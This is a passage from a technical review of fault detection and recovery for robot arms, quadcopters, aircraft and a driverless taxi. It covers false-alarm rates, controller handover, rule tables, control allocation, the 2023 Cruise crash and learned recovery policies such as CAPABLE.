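Guardian's 9 percent false-alarm rate would be far too high for component faults. At one fault per 600,000 subtasks, only one alarm in about 71,000 would be real. Task errors are much more common. If one subtask in five fails, about two thirds of the alarms are real, and retrying the subtask often takes little effort.

Pacaud and colleagues also tested how false alarms affect a working robot. On a real arm with three tasks, their base system succeeded in 34 of 60 normal runs and in 9 of 60 runs in which a person moved or swapped objects. They then added a general vision-language model, not trained on robot failures, to check each step and trigger retries. Success rose to 25 of 60 in the disturbed runs but fell to 28 of 60 in the normal runs. They attribute the fall to the model's difficulty in telling success from failure. A drop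 of six runs could be due to chance, though needless interventions would have the same effect. With Guardian as the checker, the arm succeeded in 44 normal and 38 disturbed runs.

### Experiments that assume detection

Researchers often tell the recovery system when a failure begins or what has failed. This makes it easier to judge the recovery by itself, but overstates what the complete system would achieve. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Back to the Familiar Future*. Their method, B2FF, works with a vision-language-action model that also generates a series of images, before the arm moves, of how the scene should look next. After a disturbance, a learned selector picks one of these images as a goal, and the model generates movements towards it. The disturbances were shifts of the gripper or object, or a toppled object, so the robot itself kept working normally.

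In simulation, the model succeeded in 56.3 percent of disturbed runs without recovery and 74.0 percent when B2FF started at the known time of the disturbance. When the system had to detect the starting time from the arm's own movements, it succeeded in 64.4 percent, so more than half the improvement depended on being given the starting time. Having to detect it lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point on one group of tasks but by 24 points on the longest tasks.

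A further test deliberately delayed the start of recovery. On one group of tasks, success fell from 73.3 percent with no delay to 65.8 percent with a delay of 10 simulation steps and 58.3 percent with a delay of 40, the same as with no recovery. Each figure comes from 120 runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall decline is clear.

In the runs without an added disturbance, a person marked where each attempt first went wrong, and B2FF started there. When the automatic trigger started B2FF instead, success averaged 92.0 percent, compared with 91.3 percent without recovery, and success did not fall in any group of tasks. This suggests that needless recoveries did little harm overall.

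Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the controller also knows what has failed. They train controllers for a small simulated aircraft whose ailerons or rudder can stick. A hypernetwork, a network that sets parameters of another network, adapts the controller to six numbers that indicate whether each of three control surfaces is stuck and at what angle. The simulation supplies these numbers throughout the flight.

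Marquis and Farhood suggest that a real aircraft could obtain a description of the fault by comparing the commanded and measured positions of each surface, or by estimating it from the aircraft's motion. Either method would introduce delays and errors. In one of their tests, the stuck surface jumps to a new angle every 0.2 to 1.0 seconds, so a diagnosis that arrived half a second late would often describe an angle the surface had already left. Their flight results therefore apply to a controller with a correct and immediate diagnosis. Repeating the simulations with late and wrong fault descriptions would show how much the controllers depend on such a diagnosis.

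### Handing over control

A controller that takes over partway through an action needs the machine's estimated state, the diagnosis, the phase of the task and a description of what the hand is holding. If the diagnosis points to a sensor, the system also has to recompute the state without that sensor, because the old estimate contains the sensor's error.

The new controller must also start with suitable internal state. Many controllers keep a running sum of past errors, called an integral term, which supplies the steady effort a task requires. In the earlier example, the outstretched arm needs 19.6 newton-metres at the shoulder to stay up. If the new controller relies on an integral term for this torque but starts with a sum of zero, its first command is zero torque and the arm drops. Engineers usually prevent this with bumpless transfer, which means choosing the starting sum so that the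 new controller's first command equals the old one's last.

But the fault may have distorted that last command. Suppose a joint jams for half a second while the controller commands 0.5 radians per second, so the accumulated error is 0.25 radians. If the integral term adds 10 radians per second squared for each radian of error, it has added 2.5 radians per second squared to the command, more than the healthy motor can deliver. If the joint then comes free, a controller that copied the last command would make it lunge. The system should instead restore the command from before the fault, so it has to store recent commands for at least as long as detection takes.

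Learned controllers can have internal state too. Jo and colleagues' correction network takes recent joint motion as an input, and a record filled with zeros would indicate that the robot had been standing still. The yaw policy in Wafi's drone takes the accumulated heading error as an input. Both systems need to log this information before the fault, even if another controller is active.

Queued actions cause a further delay. The model that Shin and colleagues use outputs ten movements at a time in simulation and eight on their real arm. If a disturbance occurs partway through a batch, the arm carries out the remaining movements, which were planned before the disturbance, and B2FF starts only with the next batch. At ten movements a second, a batch of ten would last one second, nearly twice the 0.56 seconds available in the drawer example.

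The system can cancel the queue, but the arm then has no commands until new ones arrive. During recovery, each call to the model takes 2.15 seconds on average. A simpler controller has to brake the arm and hold it still in the meantime, and a drone would need one that keeps it level. The system must also cut off the old controller's access to the motors as it switches, or the old controller's remaining commands will interfere with the new ones.

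## Writing a pre-specified recovery procedure

After a system diagnoses a fault, it can follow a pre-specified procedure, which usually takes one of three forms. A rule table lists the response to each event. Alternatively, the system can store a separate controller for each fault the engineers expected. The third form, reallocation, shifts a failed actuator's work to the remaining actuators. Many machines combine these forms, for instance by using a rule to decide when reallocation starts.

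### Rule tables and state machines

The failure table assigns each fault an end condition, such as holding still, but the machine also has to get there. Engineers often write the steps as a state machine, which consists of a list of modes, a list of events and a rule for every combination of the two. A very small one for the plate-carrying arm might look like this, where each entry is the mode the arm enters next:

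| Current mode | One large residual | Two seconds without one | Fault confirmed | Arm comes to rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Slowed | Working | Braking | Working |
| Slowed | Slowed | Working | Braking | Slowed |
| Braking | Braking | Braking | Braking | Holding |
| Holding | Holding | Holding | Holding | Holding |

The arm slows down at the first large residual. Once the monitor confirms a fault, the arm brakes and then holds the plate still. No event switches the arm from holding to working again, so a person has to restart it.

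An engineer can check all 16 entries by hand. The weakness in this table is the braking row, where only one event ends braking. If a speed sensor sticks at a nonzero value, the system never detects that the arm is at rest, so the arm never starts holding. A time limit on braking would fix this, but it would be a fifth event and add four entries.

The order in which the program handles events can also matter. Suppose the arm stops and the monitor confirms a fault within the same control step. If the program handles the fault first, the arm goes from working to braking to holding. If it handles the stop first, the arm stays in working mode until the fault puts it into braking mode. It then stays in braking mode, because the stop event that would have ended braking has already passed.

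Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, use simple rules to switch a quadcopter into a fault mode. A motor counts as failed when its measured speed drops to 20 percent of the commanded speed or less. A propeller counts as failed when its estimated loss of thrust exceeds 80 percent of a rotor's maximum thrust. During take-off, when the aircraft has almost no height to lose, separate rules detect failures from sudden sideways acceleration or rotation. In fault mode, the controller sets the failed rotor's thrust limit to zero and stops controlling heading.

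In simulated flights, the system diagnosed a stopped motor in 0.028 seconds and a lost propeller in 0.184 seconds. Over 20 flights with each failure, it succeeded in 100 percent of those with a stopped motor and 90 percent of those with a lost propeller. When the researchers replaced their rules with a slower, existing fault estimator, the success rates fell to 70 and 60 percent. They also flew a real quadcopter with a failed rotor through a forest.

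### Stored controllers for named faults

In the single-joint example, each control step multiplies the speed error by 1 − 0.1 g k, where g is the share of its strength the motor retains and k is the controller's gain. Engineers could store a gain of 5 for a healthy motor, 6.7 for one at 75 percent strength and 12.5 for one at 40 percent. When the gain matches the motor's strength, the error halves at each step.

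Real faults fall between the stored cases. For a motor at 60 percent strength, the gain meant for 75 percent multiplies the error by 0.6, and the gain meant for 40 percent multiplies it by 0.25. Both reduce the error, so a few stored gains can cover a wide range of severities as long as the commands stay within the motor's limits.

Some faults need new equations as well as new gains. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (Al Lawati and Akhtar, 2026) derives a controller from a model of a quadcopter that has lost a rotor. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor Carrying a Slung Payload* (Al Lawati and Akhtar, 2026) derives another for a quadcopter that loses a rotor with a load hanging beneath it. The number of controllers can grow quickly. If each combination of fault and load needs its own, ten faults and three loads require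 30 controllers to test, with 870 possible switches from one to another.

### Sharing the work among the remaining actuators

Reallocation avoids storing a separate controller for each fault. *Control allocation* (Johansen and Fossen, 2013) describes a common three-level arrangement. The top level computes the total forces and torques the machine needs. The middle level, control allocation, divides them among the actuators, and the bottom level makes each actuator follow its command. After an actuator fault, the top level can often stay the same while the middle level divides the forces and torques differently.

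Let v be the list of forces and torques the machine needs and u the list of actuator commands. Then

v = B u

where B now gives each actuator's contribution to each force or torque. If the machine has more actuators than requirements, many different commands produce the same v. A common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares, which avoids working any single actuator very hard. To find it, engineers minimise ½ uᵀu subject to B u = v. With a multiplier λ for each requirement, the condition for a minimum is

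u = Bᵀ λ

Putting this into v = B u gives λ = (B Bᵀ)⁻¹ v, and therefore

u = Bᵀ (B Bᵀ)⁻¹ v

The matrix in front of v is the pseudoinverse of B. After a fault, the system replaces B with B G, where G again holds the fraction of its strength that each actuator retains, and computes the pseudoinverse of B G.

Suppose three identical actuators push in the same direction and the machine needs 3 units of force. B is the row (1, 1, 1), and the formula gives each actuator 1 unit. If the third fails completely, the row becomes (1, 1, 0) and the other two must supply 1.5 units each. If neither can exceed 1.4, they can produce at most 2.8 together. That is 0.2 short however the work is divided, so the top level has to lower its goal to 2.8 or less.

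If the third actuator instead keeps half its strength, the row is (1, 1, 0.5) and the commands are 1.33, 1.33 and 0.67. The weak actuator gets the smallest command because each unit of command there produces less force. The formula ignores command limits. If no command can exceed 1.3, cutting the first two to that value reduces the total to 2.93. The system can correct this by fixing those two at 1.3 and recalculating the third. A command of 0.8 then supplies the remaining 0.4 units, bringing the total to 3.

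The position of the failed actuator also matters. Suppose the three actuators push on a bar that must stay level, with one at each end and one in the middle. If the middle one fails, each end actuator would have to supply 1.5 units. If the right one fails, any push from the left one tilts the bar, so the middle one would have to supply all 3 units. With a limit of 1.4 units per actuator, the machine then loses more than half its force unless the bar is allowed to tilt.

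When the actuators cannot meet every requirement, the recovery procedure needs a rule for which errors to accept. *Adaptive control allocation for constrained systems* describes a general method that minimises the size of B u − v plus a secondary penalty, such as one on how far the actuators move. Designers can weight the errors so that a drone loses some control of its heading before it loses height.

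The path planner also has to work within the lower limits. Zhou and colleagues' planner reduces the quadcopter's permitted acceleration after a failure, on the conservative assumption that only two rotors still provide thrust. If four rotors can lift three times the aircraft's weight, they can accelerate it sideways at √(3² − 1), or about 2.8, times gravity while holding its height. Two rotors can lift 1.5 times the weight, which reduces the sideways acceleration to √(1.5² − 1), or about 1.1, times gravity. These figures ignore air resistance and the planner's safety margin.

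*Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (Suhas, Salwan and colleagues, 2026) combines reallocation with a fixed rule for choosing between methods. In the simulation, one motor of a small quadcopter hovering at about 70 centimetres drops to 49.6 percent of its strength, and the aircraft has to land. A landing counts as safe if the vertical speed at first contact is at most 0.35 metres per second and the tilt, rotation, sideways speed and drift are within limits.

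The researchers compared three allocation methods. The least-squares method minimises the gap between the effect the controller commands and the effect the damaged aircraft can produce. It accounts for the motors' limits by trying all 81 combinations of the four motors being at minimum, at maximum or in between. The candidate search uses a scoring formula to pick from seven or eight adjustments that the researchers wrote for each motor. The tuned search uses the same adjustments, but an optimisation program set 13 numbers in the formula before the flights. This makes it partly learned, although the response comes from a list written in advance.

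The table gives the number of safe landings out of 30:

| Failed motor | Least squares | Candidate search | Tuned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 28 | 29 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 23 |

Suhas and colleagues then set a fixed rule that used least squares for motor 2 and the tuned search for the others. With this rule, 117 of 120 new simulated flights landed safely. The simulation supplied the failed motor's identity and remaining strength, so these results don't account for errors in diagnosis.

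The chosen severity is also at the limit of what the aircraft can survive, at least for motor 2. With the least-squares method, safe landings rose from 0 of 30 to 30 of 30 as that motor's strength increased from 49.52 to 49.58 percent. Small differences between the methods can decide the outcome this close to the limit, and the ranking could change for a milder or more severe fault.

### Giving up heading to keep position

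A quadcopter has four rotors and needs to control four quantities: total thrust and the torques for roll, pitch and yaw. With three rotors it can no longer control all four independently. According to Lu and van Kampen, the first study of control after a complete rotor failure was by Freddi, Lanzon and Longhi, who proposed giving up control of yaw. The aircraft then spins, but it can still fly to a chosen place and land.

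*Stability and control of a quadrocopter* (Mueller and D'Andrea, 2014) demonstrated such a controller on a real quadcopter. The quadcopter weighs half a kilogram, so each of its four propellers normally supplies about 1.2 newtons of thrust. After one propeller fails, the two next to it supply 2.05 newtons each and the one opposite supplies 1.02. The total is slightly more than the aircraft's weight because the aircraft leans as it spins, so part of the thrust points sideways.

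The propellers' drag torques no longer cancel. Each newton of thrust brings 0.0169 newton-metres of torque, in a direction that depends on which way the propeller turns. Air resistance on the spinning body grows by 0.00275 newton-metres for each radian per second, so the spin stops increasing at

0.0169 × (2.05 + 2.05 − 1.02) / 0.00275 = 18.9 radians per second

or about three turns a second.

In the earlier hover example, the rotor opposite the failed one had to stop as well. Mueller and D'Andrea can keep it running because the aircraft is spinning, so a sideways torque changes the direction of its spin axis, as it would for a top, instead of rolling the aircraft over. The third propeller gives the controller a second way to adjust the tilt, and in their tests the aircraft stayed closer to its target with three propellers than with two.

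To control position, the aircraft tilts the axis it spins around. An outer control loop calculates the acceleration needed to return to the target:

acceleration = −1.4 × velocity − position error

If the aircraft is at rest one metre from its target, this gives a desired acceleration of one metre per second squared towards the target, which takes a tilt of about 6 degrees. An inner loop, running 1,000 times a second, adjusts the propellers to point the axis in that direction. The researchers calculated its fixed gains in advance for an aircraft that is already spinning.

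A quadcopter that has just lost a propeller is not spinning yet, so the procedure has two stages. In the first, only the two propellers next to the failed one run, which builds up the spin. Once the spin exceeds 10 radians per second, the inner loop takes over. In a test flight, the researchers switched off a propeller while the aircraft hovered, and the inner loop took over 0.62 seconds later. The aircraft later moved one metre sideways on command and landed softly.

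The tests also revealed errors in the model. The aircraft spun at 13.7 radians per second around its vertical body axis, compared with a predicted 18.9. With two opposite propellers missing, it flew about 2.4 metres below its target height because the remaining two produced less thrust than expected. Mueller and D'Andrea tested the loss of three propellers only in simulation, with the thrust limit doubled, because the remaining propeller would have had to produce 5.4 newtons and could produce only 3.8. They did not address the loss of two adjacent propellers or how to detect a failure.

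In the first tests, a motion-capture system measured the aircraft's position and orientation. sUAS News' *Onboard quadrocopter failsafe* (2014) describes a version for human pilots that runs on the aircraft and needs only its rotation sensors. Lights on the arms blink to mark a virtual heading, so the pilot can steer the spinning aircraft with the usual commands.

### What engineers can prove about a procedure

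A program can check that a state machine has a rule for every combination of mode and event, and a way out of every mode that isn't an end condition. The next mode depends only on the current mode and the event, so checking the 16 entries of the arm's table covers sequences of any length. But the check covers only the modes and events in the table, and it assumes that the machine recognises each event correctly.

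For a stored controller, engineers usually try to prove stability, meaning that errors die out. The speed error of the single joint shrinks whenever 1 − 0.1 g k is between −1 and 1, or equivalently when g k is between 0 and 20. With a gain of 12.5, this holds for every motor strength above zero, up to and including a healthy motor's, so the proof covers fault severities that nobody has tested.

The proof assumes that each command acts on the latest measurement. If the measurement arrives one step late, the upper limit for g k falls from 20 to 10. The same gain still works for a joint at 40 percent strength, but it makes a healthy joint swing back and forth with growing speed. A false alarm that is harmless under the proof's assumption could therefore cause a violent movement. The inequality also ignores the motor's limits.

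Al Lawati and Akhtar prove a stronger result for a quadcopter with one failed rotor. They describe its path as the line where two surfaces meet. For a straight flight north at a height of two metres, one surface is the horizontal plane at that height and the other is a vertical plane running north. The controller uses thrust to bring the quadcopter onto one surface and torques to bring it onto the other. It uses the remaining freedom to set the speed along the path.

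The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the path if it starts there with a suitable velocity and orientation. If it starts close by, the error shrinks exponentially and the spin remains bounded. This holds only while the thrust is nonzero and the aircraft does not tilt too far. The mathematical model puts no upper limit on thrust. The proof also assumes that the fault diagnosis is reliable and that the controller switches at the instant of failure.

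Switching to a new controller takes time. Mueller and D'Andrea's aircraft needed 0.62 seconds to build up enough spin, and in one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, roll and pitch took nearly three seconds to settle after a propeller failure. A stability proof therefore needs a second calculation to show that the aircraft is still within the region the proof covers when the new controller takes over.

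### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In a case documented in detail, a driverless taxi in San Francisco caused further injury by carrying out a pre-specified response. At 9:29 p.m., the car, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, was driving through an intersection next to a human-driven Nissan. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

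*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed, using two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are in seconds from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 kilometres an hour |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
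| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 kilometres an hour, and its software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her along |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, in which the car slows to a stop |
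| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car would have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. After the impact, it stood still for about 0.05 seconds, then dragged her roughly 20 feet, or 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with severe injuries. According to the law firm's report, without the wheel slip the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The car's software chose its response to a collision much as a rule table would. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car moved off because the software treated the frontal collision as a side collision and selected a pullover, a manoeuvre intended to reach a minimal risk condition.

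Several errors led to that choice. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) lists three from Exponent's analysis: the car did not locate the woman, misjudged which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own position. Carrier Management (2024) reported that most of her body was outside the view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

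Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the crash is an example of a pre-specified response to a wrong diagnosis rather than recovery from a failed component. In its recall, Cruise nevertheless described the behaviour as a defect, because the software could choose to pull over when the car should have stayed still. Koopman did not investigate the crash himself, and he warns that the partly redacted reports may present Cruise as favourably as possible.

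Remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for their help and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. However, a stopped car can block traffic or be hit from behind. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged a design in which the car moved away quickly.

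Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023. It updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said that the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. It estimated from past driving data and simulations that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

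Given that range, if each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have such a collision between once every three and a half months and once every three years. Cruise had already halted its driverless service in October, after California suspended its permits. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its automated driving software was running on public roads.

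### How written procedures go wrong

The rule that ended the dragging responded to wheel slip, and it worked without the software recognising that a person was under the car. Broad rules like this are useful because engineers can't list every state in advance. A rule that stops the machine whenever its movement differs greatly from its commands can cover causes that nobody considered. But a broad rule may act late. Here, two seconds passed between the wheel spin and the degraded mode, and the car took another three to stop.

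A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Suppose the third of the three actuators in the earlier example has failed, but the system identifies the second as faulty. It commands 1.5 units from the first and third and nothing from the second, so the machine gets 1.5 units of force instead of the 2 it would have got with the original commands. Designers can reduce this risk by making the system check whether the residual shrinks after reallocation, and return to the original commands if it doesn't. The check helps only when the first response can be reversed, so it doesn't make it safe to move a car that may have someone underneath.

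The assumptions behind a procedure can also go out of date. Suhas and colleagues repeated the test with motor 2 after making their simulated quadcopter 10 percent heavier, a difference of a few grams. Both the least-squares method and the tuned search failed in all 30 landings, and they did so again when the propellers gave 10 percent less thrust at a given speed. A procedure that worked at delivery might therefore fail once an owner adds a camera or the propellers wear. Engineers can repeat the tests with a range of weights and thrusts, and program the machine not to take off outside that range.

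Finally, rules that work separately can fail together. Suppose a machine has two errors, a and b, and can switch between two controllers. In each step, the first controller changes them to

a → 0.5 a + 2 b, b → 0.5 b

and the second to

a → 0.5 a, b → 2 a + 0.5 b

Both errors eventually die out when either controller runs alone. But if an uncertain diagnosis makes the machine switch controllers at every step, the errors soon grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. Requiring each controller to run for at least five steps before the next switch prevents this growth. However, at ten steps a second, the machine may then have to keep using the wrong controller for up to half a second after a better diagnosis arrives.

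Separate units can also have incompatible fault responses. *Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2010), a survey, describes an Ariane 5 rocket in which diagnostic information replaced some of the normal flight data shortly before the crash. The control system was not designed to interpret this information. Invalid data needs an explicit marker, and the receiving unit needs a rule for responding to it, such as using a second sensor.

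## Training a recovery policy before deployment

Engineers can't write a separate response to each of thousands of faults, so they sometimes train one neural network policy on many simulated faults. When training ends, they fix the network's parameters and install it, whereas some other controllers keep adjusting their parameters during operation.

### Inferring a fault from commands and movements

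The policy usually has no direct measurement of the fault. When a joint is at rest, its angle and speed look the same whether the motor is healthy or jammed. The policy therefore needs a record of recent commands and the movements that followed them.

Suppose the single joint from earlier is already turning and, on a command of 1 radian per second squared, gains only 0.04 radians per second in a step instead of 0.1. The cause could be a motor at 40 percent strength or friction that takes away 0.6 radians per second squared. A larger command tells the two apart:

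| Command (rad/s²) | Speed gained, healthy joint | Motor at 40 percent | Extra friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The record of recent steps has to be long enough to contain different commands, but a longer record takes more time to fill with movements made after the fault. Jo and colleagues use the last 6 steps, and Khoshnazar and colleagues use the last 16. Five steps after a joint locks, 11 of the 16 entries in the longer record still describe a healthy arm.

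### Choosing the training faults

The engineers decide which faults the policy meets in training and how often. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters θ to increase

J(θ) = Σ p(f) R(θ, f)

where p(f) is the share of training runs with fault f, and R(θ, f) is the average total reward the policy earns under that fault. Healthy operation counts as one of the values of f. If a fault has a share of zero, the policy's response to it depends entirely on what it learned from other conditions.

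Khoshnazar and colleagues gave healthy operation 10 percent of the training for their system, CAPABLE. They divided the rest among locked joints in proportion to how much each lock had lowered the uncorrected model's success rate. Suppose there are only two faults, and the model succeeds in 95 percent of healthy runs, 35 percent with the first joint locked and 75 percent with the fifth locked. The drops are 60 and 20 percentage points, so the two faults get 67.5 and 22.5 percent of the training.

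In a second version, the researchers weighted every combination of task and condition equally, which raised the healthy share to about 38 percent. Success with a healthy arm rose from 90.8 to 92.3 percent, but success with a joint that had been locked in training fell from 86.7 to 71.5 percent.

Designers also have to decide whether to include faults that make the task impossible. Jo and colleagues did not train with the second or fourth joint from the base locked, because the arm could rarely finish the task that way and the failed attempts would have made poor training examples. Marquis and Farhood let the control surfaces of their simulated aircraft stick at no more than half of full deflection. If one aileron sticks at its limit, the other may have to oppose it constantly, which leaves too little control to deal with wind.

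Marquis and Farhood also varied when the fault began. In some training flights nothing failed, in some a control surface was stuck from the start, and in others it stuck at a random moment. The last type exposes the policy to the moment the fault begins, which may be in the middle of a turn.

### Where the training signal comes from

Training also requires some way to tell good responses from bad ones. Jo and colleagues use a written rule to train their correction network, J-PARC. They run each task twice from the same starting position, once with a healthy arm and once with a locked joint, and save the healthy hand's path as waypoints. The rule leaves the command unchanged while the damaged arm's hand is within 2 centimetres of the next waypoint, and otherwise directs the hand towards that waypoint.

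Suppose a command of 0.4 normally moves the hand 2 centimetres. If the hand is 3 centimetres from the next waypoint, the rule issues a command of 0.6 towards it. J-PARC learns to output the difference between this command and the original one. The method needs a healthy reference path for every training task, which is easy to get in simulation but harder in a kitchen where people move things around.

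People can also supply the examples. In *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control*, Arslan and Erkent (2026) steered a damaged simulated arm with a mouse and keyboard. They recorded 128 episodes in conditions where the original model had failed, and added 50 episodes of that model controlling a healthy arm. Each recording includes a number for each of the arm's seven joints, from 0 for a locked joint to 1 for a healthy one.

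Their model takes those seven numbers as input during operation as well as training, so a real robot would need a diagnosis module to supply them. Jo and colleagues use fault labels only during training. CAPABLE needs no fault labels or demonstrations of recovery. Its policy learns by trial and error from a reward for completing the task, and its fault estimator learns mainly by predicting how the arm will move.

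### Replacing a controller or correcting it

A learned policy can replace the normal controller or add a correction to its commands. A replacement can use everything the damaged machine can still do, but it must also learn the task. Pham and colleagues designed a replacement policy for one drawer task. When Khoshnazar and colleagues trained it on 28 tasks, with the same amount of training as CAPABLE, it succeeded in only 19.6 percent of healthy runs.

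CAPABLE leaves an existing vision-language-action model unchanged and adds a correction to its six arm commands, three for moving the hand and three for rotating it:

executed command = model's command + 0.1 u

Each entry of u is between −1 and 1, so the correction changes each command by at most 0.1. The system then clips the sum to the permitted range of −1 to 1. The gripper command passes through unchanged. At the start of training, u is zero, so the arm behaves exactly as it did before.

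The limit restricts how much a correction can help or harm. Suppose the model commands 0.5 and a fault reduces the hand's movement to 85 percent of the intended distance. A correction of about 0.09 makes up the difference. If the hand moves only 60 percent of the intended distance, the largest correction raises this to 72 percent. The model may still finish the task in more steps, since it keeps issuing commands based on new camera images. A mistaken correction has a small effect in any one step, but ten of the largest corrections in the same direction move the arm as far as one full-size command.

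A correction this small can't stop the arm either. If the model commands 0.8 towards the drawer, the executed command is at least 0.7. Training also rewards CAPABLE only for completing the task, not for stopping, holding still or backing out. A learned correction of this type covers the rows of the failure table that end in finishing the task, and the system needs another component to determine when it shouldn't finish.

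### How CAPABLE estimates what each joint can do

At each control step, CAPABLE builds a list of 28 numbers for each of the seven joints. The list contains the joint's angle, speed and latest movement, the model's command, the executed command, the hand's actual movement and the position within the current batch of commands. The remaining six numbers are the joint's column of the Jacobian matrix, which describes how a small turn of that joint changes the hand's position and orientation.

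Suppose an arm is stretched out horizontally, with the hand 0.8 metres from the shoulder and 0.4 metres from the elbow. If the shoulder turns at s radians per second and the elbow at e, the hand rises at

0.8 s + 0.4 e metres per second

The numbers 0.8 and 0.4 are one row of the Jacobian. If the shoulder jams, the elbow has to turn at 1 radian per second to raise the hand at 0.4 metres per second. If the elbow jams, the shoulder has to turn at only half that speed. The same fault therefore has different consequences in different joints, and those consequences change as the arm moves.

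CAPABLE reduces each joint's last 16 lists to 32 numbers with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. The network uses the same parameters for every joint and its input contains no joint number, so training on a locked first joint also changes how the system processes the third joint's record. A second network combines the seven summaries with the current Jacobian to produce 64 numbers that describe what the arm can still do. These numbers scale and shift values inside the policy that computes the correction.

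Two further networks train this estimator by predicting how far each joint and the hand will move in the next step. The training minimises

L = L(joints) + L(hand) + 0.25 L(consistency)

The first two terms grow with the errors in the predicted joint and hand movements. The third compares the hand's actual movement with the movement the Jacobian gives for the predicted joint angles. For instance, if the networks predict that a jammed shoulder will turn by 0.02 radians, the error in the first term is 0.02 radians. The error in the third is 1.6 centimetres, because that turn would have raised the outstretched hand by that much. The estimator can reduce both errors by detecting from the record that the shoulder has not been following its commands.

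### Success on a joint that never failed in training

Khoshnazar and colleagues used the 28 of the 40 tasks in the LIBERO simulation benchmark that met two conditions. The uncorrected model had to succeed at least 80 percent of the time with a healthy arm, and at least one training fault had to leave it some chance of success and room for improvement. They trained CAPABLE with the first, fifth, sixth or seventh joint locked, and never with a fault in the third. They repeated the training three times from different random starting parameters.

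The table gives average success rates in percent. The plain history encoder is a version of CAPABLE in which one network reads the records of all seven joints together, with almost the same number of parameters. DEFT, a method by Briscoe-Martinez and colleagues, generates whole movements for a damaged arm. Khoshnazar and colleagues retrained it for their own tasks.

| Method | Healthy arm | Joint locked in training | Third joint locked |
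|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 91.4 | 41.6 | 24.8 |
| Classical redundancy resolution | 81.6 | 61.3 | 32.9 |
| Plain history encoder | 88.1 | 73.8 | 41.9 |
| CAPABLE | 90.8 | 86.7 | 59.3 |
| DEFT, told the fault and the goal | 89.7 | 70.1 | 62.8 |

Classical redundancy resolution estimates how well each joint responds and uses a pseudoinverse to shift the hand's commanded movement onto the responsive joints. In the example above, it would turn the shoulder at 0.4 and the elbow at 0.2 radians per second to raise the hand at 0.4 metres per second. After the shoulder jams, it would command only the elbow, at 1 radian per second. The method needs no training and receives no fault labels.

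CAPABLE beat the classical method by 26 points when the third joint was locked. The classical method also lowered performance on a healthy arm by nearly ten points, possibly because healthy joints sometimes lag behind their commands and the method then treats them as partly failed. Activating the method only after a fault detector raises an alarm could avoid most of that loss, but the method would still trail CAPABLE under faults.

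The classical method did better here than in the comparison by Jo and colleagues, where a classical method given the identity of the faulty joint slightly lowered success. The two studies used different formulas and tasks, so neither result establishes what classical control can do. Both classical methods correct one step at a time, while DEFT plans a whole movement. Given information about the fault and the goal, DEFT did slightly better than CAPABLE on the third joint.

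CAPABLE succeeded 0.6 percentage points less often than the uncorrected model on a healthy arm. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, but even a small real loss would matter if the correction always runs. With one fault in 600,000 actions, as assumed earlier, a loss of 0.6 points would mean 3,600 additional failed actions between faults. CAPABLE gains about 45 points when one of the joints it was trained on locks, so the arm would have to work for about 8,000 actions with the locked joint to make up for those failures. At a minute per action, that is over 130 hours. The system could avoid the loss by keeping the correction at zero until a monitor detects a fault.

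Khoshnazar and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. Giving each joint its own encoder lowered success with the third joint locked from 59.3 to 45.8 percent, despite adding 50 percent more parameters. Success with the joints that failed in training fell much less, from 86.7 to 80.1 percent, so the shared encoder helps mainly with joints that never failed in training. With the third joint locked, success was 43.7 percent without the prediction loss and 39.4 percent without any history.

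### Faults that begin partway and other new faults

In most of these runs, the joint was locked from the start. The researchers also locked the third joint after 32, 64 or 96 control steps, which comes closest to a failure in the middle of an action. Without retraining, they tested four further types of fault in the same joint. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three onset times or severities except for the lock from the start:

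| Fault in the third joint | Uncorrected model | Plain history encoder | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked from the start | 24.8 | 41.9 | 59.3 |
| Locked partway | 50.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 |
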